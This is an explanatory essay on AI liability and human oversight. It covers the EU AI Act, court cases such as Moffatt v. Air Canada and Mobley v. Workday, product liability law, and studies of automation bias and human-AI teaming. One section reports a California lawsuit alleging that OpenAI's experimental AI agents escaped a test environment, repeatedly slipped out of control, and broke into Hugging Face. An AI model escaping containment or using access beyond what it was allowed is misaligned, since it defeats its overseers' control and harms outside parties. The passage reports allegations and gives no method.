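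In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* points out that no provision of the Act plainly orders deployers to have a human oversee the system. Article 26(2) specifies who should oversee it, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow the developer's instructions. If a careless developer left oversight out of those instructions, the deployer could argue that it had no duty to provide any. In Principle rejects that reading because the Act requires the instructions to describe oversight measures and its preamble treats oversight as a condition of safety. This is probably right, but a deployer shouldn't have to infer its main duty from the preamble.

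A mismatch between duties and control is harder to resolve through interpretation. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, compare this duty with the causes of the bias that psychologists have identified. The developer controls the interface and instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, training, working environment and whether reviewers have to account for their results. A developer can therefore meet a narrow reading of its duty by displaying a warning on the screen, even if the deployer doubles the reviewers' caseload.

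Laux and Ruschemeier also see the opposite risk. A developer anxious to comply might design the system to make reviewers doubt its outputs, so that they reject too many. The deployer and the affected persons would bear the consequences of those mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards, the European technical standards that support the Act, to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and they want both the developer and the deployer held accountable.

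### When a deployer becomes a developer

A deployer can also take on the developer's duties, sometimes without noticing. Under Article 25(1) of the AI Act, this happens if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

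A modification is substantial if the developer did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. An employer that uses a setting described in the instructions to raise the cut-off from 20 to 30 remains a deployer. If it instead retrains the ranking on its own past hires, it has probably become a developer, unless the original assessment covered such retraining.

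A deployer is most likely to take on a developer's duties by accident when it changes a system's purpose, because this requires no engineering. Suppose a personnel department pastes job applications into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best ten. The developer may have sold the chatbot for drafting and research, but filtering job applications is a listed high-risk use. On the wording of Article 25, the employer is now responsible for the risk management, documentation and conformity assessment required of a developer, even though it did not build the model and cannot inspect it.

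The original developer must then give the new one the information and technical access it needs. This duty does not apply if the original developer clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, which developers can do in their usage policies. The employer in the example would then have all the duties but little of the knowledge needed to meet them. It would do better to buy a tool whose developer has accepted hiring as an intended purpose.

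### Answering for what the machine said

The AI Act divides up duties but gives injured people no right to claim damages, so they have to seek compensation under other laws. One of the best-known cases so far was about an air fare.

Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to Ontario after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not grant the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. The airline argued that he could have found the right information on the linked page and suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

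The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it in February 2024. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. According to Business Law Today, Moffatt won about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a narrower precedent than its fame suggests. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It did not hold that a company is liable for every false output. Sookman (2024) notes that the airline offered no evidence about what kind of chatbot it used, and might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the chatbot. He also mentions a report that the chatbot did not use AI. The principle that a business is responsible for its automated tools is decades older, and Sookman cites an American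 insurer that had to honour a renewal issued by its computer.

Developers that serve the public directly face similar claims. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements by its AI.

California has since barred Air Canada's argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses said in *AB 316* (2025) that it knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence, and its only example of an attempt was Air Canada.

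The bill's opponents, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system had behaved, including evidence on whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. Senators amended it in September 2025. The resulting text, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, expressly allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, meaning their share of the blame.

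The amendment makes the law more useful for dividing responsibility, because defendants would have to argue about what people and companies did. If the nursing example took place in California, the developer could not argue that the model had acted on its own, but it could show that its instructions limited the tool to office jobs and that the employer ignored them.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

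Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

American discrimination law mainly binds employers, employment agencies and their agents, so Mobley had to show that Workday, a software vendor, fit one of these categories. In 2024 the federal court in San Francisco rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because the complaint did not show that it recruited candidates for employers. But the court accepted that Workday could be an agent. As Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, it was plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting and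 advancing candidates.

A supplier's responsibility depends on what the employer handed over to it. A tool that rejects applicants performs a hiring function, unlike a spreadsheet that a recruiter uses to sort names. As in the SCHUFA case on credit scores, a supplier can be responsible for decisions that its customers have in effect left to it, even if it says it only informs them.

In May 2025 the court conditionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the legal bar at this stage as low. Mobley met it by alleging that all the rejections resulted from a single policy of using Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants".

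According to HR Dive, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination statute does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, where a neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view. An order of 6 March 2026 on Workday's attempt to have parts of the complaint dismissed changed little, according to Bussing in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

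The plaintiffs then amended the complaint for a third time. The court denied most of Workday's next motion but granted parts of it, according to the law firm Duane Morris. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not apply when it screened people outside the state for jobs outside the state. Judge Rita Lin apparently let such claims proceed because the alleged conduct took place at Workday's California headquarters, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed In Lawsuit Against Workday's AI* (2026). All these rulings concern whether Mobley may pursue his claims, not whether the tools discriminated.

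Mobley's theory makes sense as far as knowledge is concerned, because a vendor that screens for many employers can compare results across all of them, while an employer that rejected him once had no reason to see a pattern. Treating the vendor as the employers' agent adds it as a defendant but doesn't excuse the employers, since someone who acts through an agent generally remains liable.

### Is a chatbot a product?

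Under product liability law, someone hurt by a product usually has to prove only that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm, not that the manufacturer was careless. In the United States, it is unsettled whether software, especially software that talks, counts as a product.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to artificial characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in October 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". Under this distinction, a missing age check would count as a product defect, but an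 opinion voiced by a character would not. The distinction is less clear for a chatbot trained to sound affectionate, because its design and expression are largely the same thing.

No higher court will rule on the distinction in this case. The parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed it in January 2026, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, had warned that early victories of this kind could give plaintiffs false hope.

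The next test may come in San Francisco, where a court has coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Plaintiffs may also be able to win without the court treating the software as a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, although the court had declined to extend product liability to the companies.

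#### The revised EU directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, defines software as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It covers products marketed from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it on the market or into service becomes liable as a manufacturer. Article 25 of the AI Act has a similar rule.

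The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

1. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protects trade secrets.
2. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
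3. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The second matters most for AI because it connects liability with the AI Act. If a developer ignores the Act's safety requirements, a court may later presume that its product was defective.

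However, the directive offers very little help with decisions by employers, lenders and benefits agencies. It covers compensation for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. A patient injured because a faulty triage system sent them home can therefore use it. Its preamble states that discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely economic loss do not trigger liability by themselves, which rules out a claim by an applicant rejected because of a faulty ranking.

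A proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped the applicant. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims that depend on someone's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and presume under certain conditions that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission's example was a person who suffered discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it later did so.

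Rejected applicants in the EU must therefore rely on national discrimination and tort law, and on Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for material and non-material damage caused by a breach of the GDPR, such as a prohibited automated decision. The claimant must prove the damage and its link to the breach, without the presumptions available to the patient.

### California's suit against OpenAI

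In earlier cases, a developer could usually blame a customer or a user. California's suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026, tests developer liability where there was no customer or user. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had built the models and was running them itself.

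The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, the latter meaning conduct that endangers the community at large. It makes these allegations:

- **Knowledge.** OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. It learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, days later. It has since admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.
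- **Prevention.** OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while it experimented, and it tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint therefore calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since.

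OpenAI's reply may help it show that it did no worse than its competitors, but it does little to rebut the charge that the problem was foreseeable, because if every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI could expect it too. The court has not yet decided whether the facts are as California alleges, or whether public nuisance, which people associate more with pollution than with software tests, covers them.

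The case doesn't involve a decision about a job or a loan, but it could still influence cases that do, because a court would have to decide how much testing and monitoring the public can demand of a developer. Some US senators want to settle the matter by statute instead. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push to hold both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable.

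### "We cannot foresee every use"

Developers commonly answer such claims by saying that they cannot foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose system. OpenAI makes a similar argument in a Florida case where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's position that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

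When a model has hundreds of millions of users, some will use it in ways that nobody at its developer imagined. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor how people use it. Making developers pay for every misuse would also give the deployer less reason to be careful, though the deployer is often the only party that knows what the system is for.

But the law rarely demands this much foresight. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to address the risks of the intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The revised Product Liability Directive likewise assesses a product by its reasonably foreseeable use, and it generally allows a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The developer of a hiring tool can predict that a model trained on past hiring decisions may repeat their biases, because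 researchers and journalists have documented this for years.

The reply is therefore strongest for the developer of a general-purpose model when a customer did not disclose how it would use the model. It is weak for a company that sells a hiring tool to employers, and weaker still for OpenAI's own experiments, where OpenAI chose the use. In the Florida case, much depends on what the gunman typed, because a company that processes every message may know more about a user's plans than the maker of an ordinary tool could.

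A developer that can't foresee a use can still tell its customers what it tested and what it didn't. If a hospital learns that nobody has tested a model on children, it can run its own trial or decide not to use the model. If the developer withholds what it knows about testing, its failure to foresee how the hospital would use the model is no longer a good excuse.

### The moral crumple zone

While organisations argue about what they could have foreseen, an individual often gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human nearest to a complex automated system may similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened.

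One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. They made serious errors, and public accounts focused more on those errors than on the automation that had left them out of practice.

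The law can produce the same result. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but that the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had cut the crew from two operators to one. The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone.

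The investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention, as well as Uber's poor assessment of risk and poor supervision of its operators. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. They decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vasquez was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job and she could have done it. But she alone faced criminal punishment, although Uber was responsible for most of the choices that made her lapse fatal. The idea of the moral crumple zone can be abused to excuse every reviewer who signs without reading. Blame should depend on how much control a person had. A reviewer with ten minutes, the full file and the power to say no should answer for a careless signature. If the reviewer had only a coloured light and thirty seconds, the manager who arranged the work that way should take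 most of the blame.

### What contracts and role descriptions can do

Much of this can be settled before anything goes wrong. The contract between developer and deployer is the place to match duties with knowledge. A deployer should ask for:

- the uses and groups of people for which the developer has tested the system, with error rates, and those for which it hasn't;
- notice before any update that could change results, and prompt notice of faults that other customers find;
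- access to logs, and help in explaining a contested decision to the affected person or a court;
- an indemnity, meaning a promise to reimburse the deployer, for harm from faults in the model itself.

In return, the developer can fairly ask the deployer to use the system only for its intended purpose, supply suitable data and report errors. The contract should also list the changes that would make the deployer a developer under Article 25.

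A contract can only move money and information between the companies that sign it, so it can't take away the affected person's rights. The revised Product Liability Directive also forbids manufacturers to exclude their liability to injured people by contract. An indemnity covers losses only up to its cap. Suppose an employer pays €20,000 a year for the hiring tool, and the developer's standard terms limit its liability to one year's fees. If each of the 480 rejected applicants wins €1,000, the claims total €480,000, of which the developer covers €20,000 and the employer pays €460,000. Small employers can rarely negotiate such terms, so they may need insurance or a simpler tool.

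Role descriptions divide responsibility within the deployer. The reviewer should answer for how they use the time, information and authority they have. The manager who sets the caseload should answer for it, and a named senior person should answer for the decision to buy the system and to keep using it. The reviewer's role description should also state that rejecting an output in good faith is not misconduct, even if the output later proves right. Otherwise reviewers learn that agreeing with the system is safer for them.

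A job description that makes a reviewer "responsible for the accuracy of all decisions", combined with a quota of 300 files a day, turns the reviewer into a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for errors they had little power to prevent. Over eight hours without a break, that quota allows 96 seconds per file. The employer should either lower the quota or reduce the duty to checks a person can complete in that time, and accept responsibility for the errors those checks will miss.

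## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Reasonable caseloads and clear role descriptions help only if reviewers can recognise a wrong output. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that they usually can't.

Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk-scoring tools. Some restrict solely automated decisions, others rely on officials to use their discretion, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight. He finds that people can't reliably perform the checks that the policies assign to them. As a result, he says, the policies give legislators and the public a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems and to blame front-line staff for the results.

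None of the policies Green reviewed defined meaningful oversight, but Green found three common elements: the reviewer is allowed to override the system, understands it, and weighs all the relevant information. California has since made nearly the same elements legal requirements. If Green is right, allowing reviewers to override the system and ensuring they understand it will do little to improve decisions, and few reviewers will manage to weigh all the relevant information.

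Reviewers can accept outputs they should reject (over-reliance), reject outputs they should accept (under-reliance), or accept an output more readily when it matches a prejudice (selective reliance). The evidence differs for each.

### Over-reliance: experts who follow a wrong suggestion

Expertise doesn't protect people from automation bias. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each one, an AI system suggested a category on the standard scale for breast images. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience, even though they had the images and training they needed to notice the mistake.

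Police officers have made similar errors outside the laboratory. Green cites research on live facial recognition in London, where officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong, the first known case of its kind in the United States.

Psychologists divide such errors into two types. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it, as the Detroit police did. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. A recruiter who never opens an application because the software ranked it low may be making this second error, and nothing on the screen will prompt the recruiter to check it.

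### Under-reliance: hiring, lending and bail

Professionals can also trust a system too little. For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The experiment took place in 2023 and had three steps:

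1. Members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to pay back.
2. The researchers trained models on the results to predict who would do well. A "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality. A "generic" AI used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.
3. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They decided with the fair AI, with the generic AI or alone, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had actually performed.

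Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but they largely relied on their own judgment. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Participants who had an AI earned no more than those who decided alone.

The AI's influence was weak, but it still changed who got chosen. Participants without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, so their review did not filter out the discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone cannot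 prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

American judges have also departed from algorithmic advice on a large scale. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), citing an earlier study, reports that the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level. In Virginia, too, judges often overrode recommendations to release people and relied on the score less over time.

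Green treats these overrides as harmful because they kept more people in jail. That is reasonable if the scores were meant to reduce detention, but higher detention doesn't show that the judges predicted badly. When a judge detains someone whom the tool would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back for trial. The field data are therefore better evidence that judges often disagree with the tool than that they make mistakes.

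The type of task may explain why radiologists trusted their system too much and judges trusted theirs too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that research on automation bias has mostly studied diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists, such as reading a scan or finding a fault in a cockpit. Research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it err, has mostly studied predictions of what people will do. Even an excellent model will often be wrong about who repays a loan, so its users will see it fail. Hiring, lending and bail decisions all involve predicting what people will do, so deployers in these fields should not assume that their reviewers will agree with the system too often.

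### Selective reliance: the same score, a different response

A reviewer who accepts a normal share of outputs overall can still treat one group of people worse. Green and Chen tested for this in 2018 with 554 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each was to miss trial or be arrested again if released. Some participants also saw a prediction from a risk model the researchers had built to resemble those used in American courts. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew what had happened and paid participants according to their accuracy.

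For each defendant, they measured the influence of the score as

*I* = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*),

where *t* is the average estimate of the people who saw the score, *c* is the average estimate of those who did not, and *r* is the score itself. If people without the score estimate a risk of 30%, the score is 50% and people who see it estimate 40%, then *I* is 0.5, meaning that the score moved them half of the way.

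The participants who saw the score were still less accurate than the score itself. They also could not tell how well they were doing, and the more confident they were, the worse they tended to perform. Although the model did not use race, a score that suggested raising the estimate influenced participants 25.9% more strongly if the defendant was black. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to depart from the score towards a higher risk for black defendants than for white ones.

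*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, by Green and Chen, reports a second experiment that extended the test to loan applications and tried several ways of presenting the score. Nearly every version made people more accurate than they were without help. But no version led people to rely on the model more when it was accurate and less when it was not, and racial bias remained in all of them.

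*Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* objects that such experiments reveal little about courts, because the participants lack the training and professional commitments that guide judges. Green and Chen accept that their results may not carry over to courts. The objection casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the general pattern, because researchers have found something similar among real judges. Green cites several studies in which judges treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

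Racial disparities can widen for reasons less personal than prejudice, as Kentucky's experience shows. The study behind the 35% figure found no effect of the scores on racial disparities, but a later study found that they had widened the gap. According to a summary by De-Arteaga and colleagues, part of the increase arose because judges in whiter counties followed the tool's advice more often, which could have happened even if each judge treated everyone in their own court alike. The rest came from judges overriding low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was black, which fits selective reliance much better.

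The Joint Research Centre's experiment is less clear on this point than its conclusion suggests. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to favour the kinds of people they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But they also found that personal preferences affected choices as much without AI as with either system. A preference for men and a grade that favours men can each make a man more likely to be chosen, so he will do best when both are present. This can happen without selective reliance, in which the preference makes people trust the grade more.

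### The hotline staff who got past faulty scores

The best evidence against Green comes from a fault in a scoring tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its staff decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the tool, which scored each report from 1 to 20 using records on welfare, crime and health. The county later discovered that the tool had been misreading some of those records, often as zero, so staff had seen incorrect scores.

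De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those that the law required staff to investigate. Staff treated reports with the same displayed score differently, which they would not have done if they had simply followed the tool. Among reports that displayed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others.

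The investigations suggest that these were good decisions. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated reports in the same band. Nobody visited the families whose reports staff had screened out, so the comparison leaves out any children the staff missed.

Staff did less well when the score was too high. The highest-scoring reports carried a label that made investigation mandatory unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Staff investigated 57% of the reports that carried this label by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports that carried it. In a study of Maryland sentencing, by contrast, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, and were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences.

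The hotline staff may never have noticed that a score was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the correct data in the county's records, so they may simply have formed their own view of the family. That still protected children, but a reviewer who saw only the score could not have done the same. The staff had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and most of the incorrect scores were close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary any of these conditions, so they can't say which mattered most.

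Green acknowledges this study, but also cites evidence that a system's errors make experts' judgements worse. He claims that people can't catch errors reliably, and a study of one county doesn't refute that. But the study does show that ordinary employees with a heavy responsibility can reject a faulty output, even when they have to ask a supervisor to override it.

### Do people and AI do better together?

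Individual studies can point either way, so *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a reviewer in the loop does.

The study compared humans and AI working together with humans alone, and with whichever of the two did better alone. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

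People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. So if only accuracy mattered, it would on average have been better to let whichever of the two performed better decide alone.

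The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When the human was better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a human made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with tasks from one set of experiments that used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
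| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

People who are good at a task may also know better when to trust their own judgment. Someone who knows birds can see that the AI has confused two species, but a person who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

#### What generative AI has changed

Most of the systems in that analysis classified or predicted things rather than generating text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, extract the data and update the results. The run of 26 October 2026 covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis.

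| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Combination against humans alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect of explanations | Not significant | Larger gain over humans alone |
| Effect of dividing the task between human and AI | Not significant | Larger gain on both comparisons |

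Generative AI has therefore not removed the problem. The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. A new finding is that people did best when they and the AI handled different parts of a task, an arrangement only three experiments had tested in 2024. This finding suggests that asking a person to redo the AI's whole decision may be a poor use of their time, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that they have not established what caused the difference.

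The 2026 analysis also found that crowdworkers, like those Green and Chen recruited, tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did. This supports the objection that crowdworkers are a poor guide to professionals, at least in how much they benefit from AI.

Both analyses have limits as evidence about oversight. More than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included the AI working alone. Each stage of its automated process was checked on 30 papers, which is few for a review of this size. It includes only peer-reviewed work, so it also tends to lag behind the newest models.

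An average also counts all errors of the same kind equally. A reviewer might reduce overall accuracy slightly but prevent a few disastrous mistakes, a trade that could be worthwhile in medicine or child protection. The pooled figures can't show whether this happens, but they are enough to show that a legislator can't assume a human will make an accurate system more accurate.

### When review helps

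The most important condition is probably that reviewers have information the system lacks. The hotline staff had such information, but the hiring and lending professionals saw only the characteristics that the AI had already used. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, a risk analyst in lending can consider, for example, that an applicant's income has dropped because of parental benefits, or that the applicant owns property that could secure the loan.

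Expertise helps when it makes the reviewer better than the system at the task, as in the bird example, but the radiologist example shows that it isn't sufficient. People can also lose expertise they no longer practise. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether hotline staff hired after the tool's introduction would do as well as those who had learned to read the records without it. Nobody can answer that from their data, but an employer whose new recruits have only ever worked with a ranking has reason to worry about it.

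Feedback lets reviewers learn when to trust the system over their own judgment. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants complained that they had no way of knowing whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. Many real reviewers have the same problem. A lender learns which borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, so its staff see when the system approved a loan it should have refused, but almost never when it refused one it should have approved.

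Earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that time pressure and complex tasks can increase over-reliance. The hotline staff had time to look through the records, but a reviewer without time can't use extra information even if it is easy to reach.

A reviewer who has all of this may still not override the system. The EDPS points out that people may fear the consequences if the system later proves right. The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues saw their role as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. An employer that relies on its recruiters to resist a discriminatory ranking may therefore have to tell them explicitly to do so.

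### Have explanations and warnings worked?

#### Explanations

Most of the research that Green reviews suggests that explaining a system's output does not help reviewers catch more mistakes, although many policies assume it does. Explanations did not help people make better use of predictions, and they could make people trust a wrong output more. In one study, they had this effect even when they were unrelated to how the algorithm worked. Showing people a model's inner workings also made them worse at detecting its errors.

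The 2024 analysis likewise found that explanations made no significant difference, and neither did showing how confident the AI was. In the 2026 analysis, however, people using generative AI improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave an explanation.

These findings may be compatible. Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100. With an explanation, a reviewer might overturn ten fewer correct outputs but also miss two more wrong ones. The number of correct final decisions would rise by eight, even though the reviewer caught fewer of the system's errors. An explanation that helps someone do a task can therefore hinder someone whose job is to find mistakes.

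The Allegheny tool showed a score without explaining it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the data behind the score might have exposed the fault, since staff could have noticed the zeros. But they think it equally possible that staff would have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records. An explanation that prompts reviewers to check the original records is likely to be safer than one they use instead of the records.

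#### Warnings and training

Automation bias persisted in studies even when people had been trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output, according to a research review that Green cites. This casts doubt on whether the AI Act's rule on awareness of the bias will work. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the bias is difficult to combat because its technical, psychological and social causes interact, and that researchers often understand it as a problem of attention. Reviewers who know they tend to trust the machine can still fail to look closely at the 200th file of the day.

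In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, researchers told participants using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those using the fair AI that relying on it would not. Participants followed both systems equally. No group used the generic AI without the warning, so the warning may have had some effect, but not enough to make people more careful with the discriminatory system than with the fair one.

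A warning can also address the wrong problem. The only psychological bias the AI Act names is automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. Reviewers who already ignore good advice, as many in this experiment did, might follow it even less after a warning about that bias.

People seem to be more careful when they have to answer for their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. They also cite evidence on the opposite problem, aversion to algorithms, which is weaker when people have some control over the algorithm's output. Unlike a warning, both measures change the reviewer's situation.

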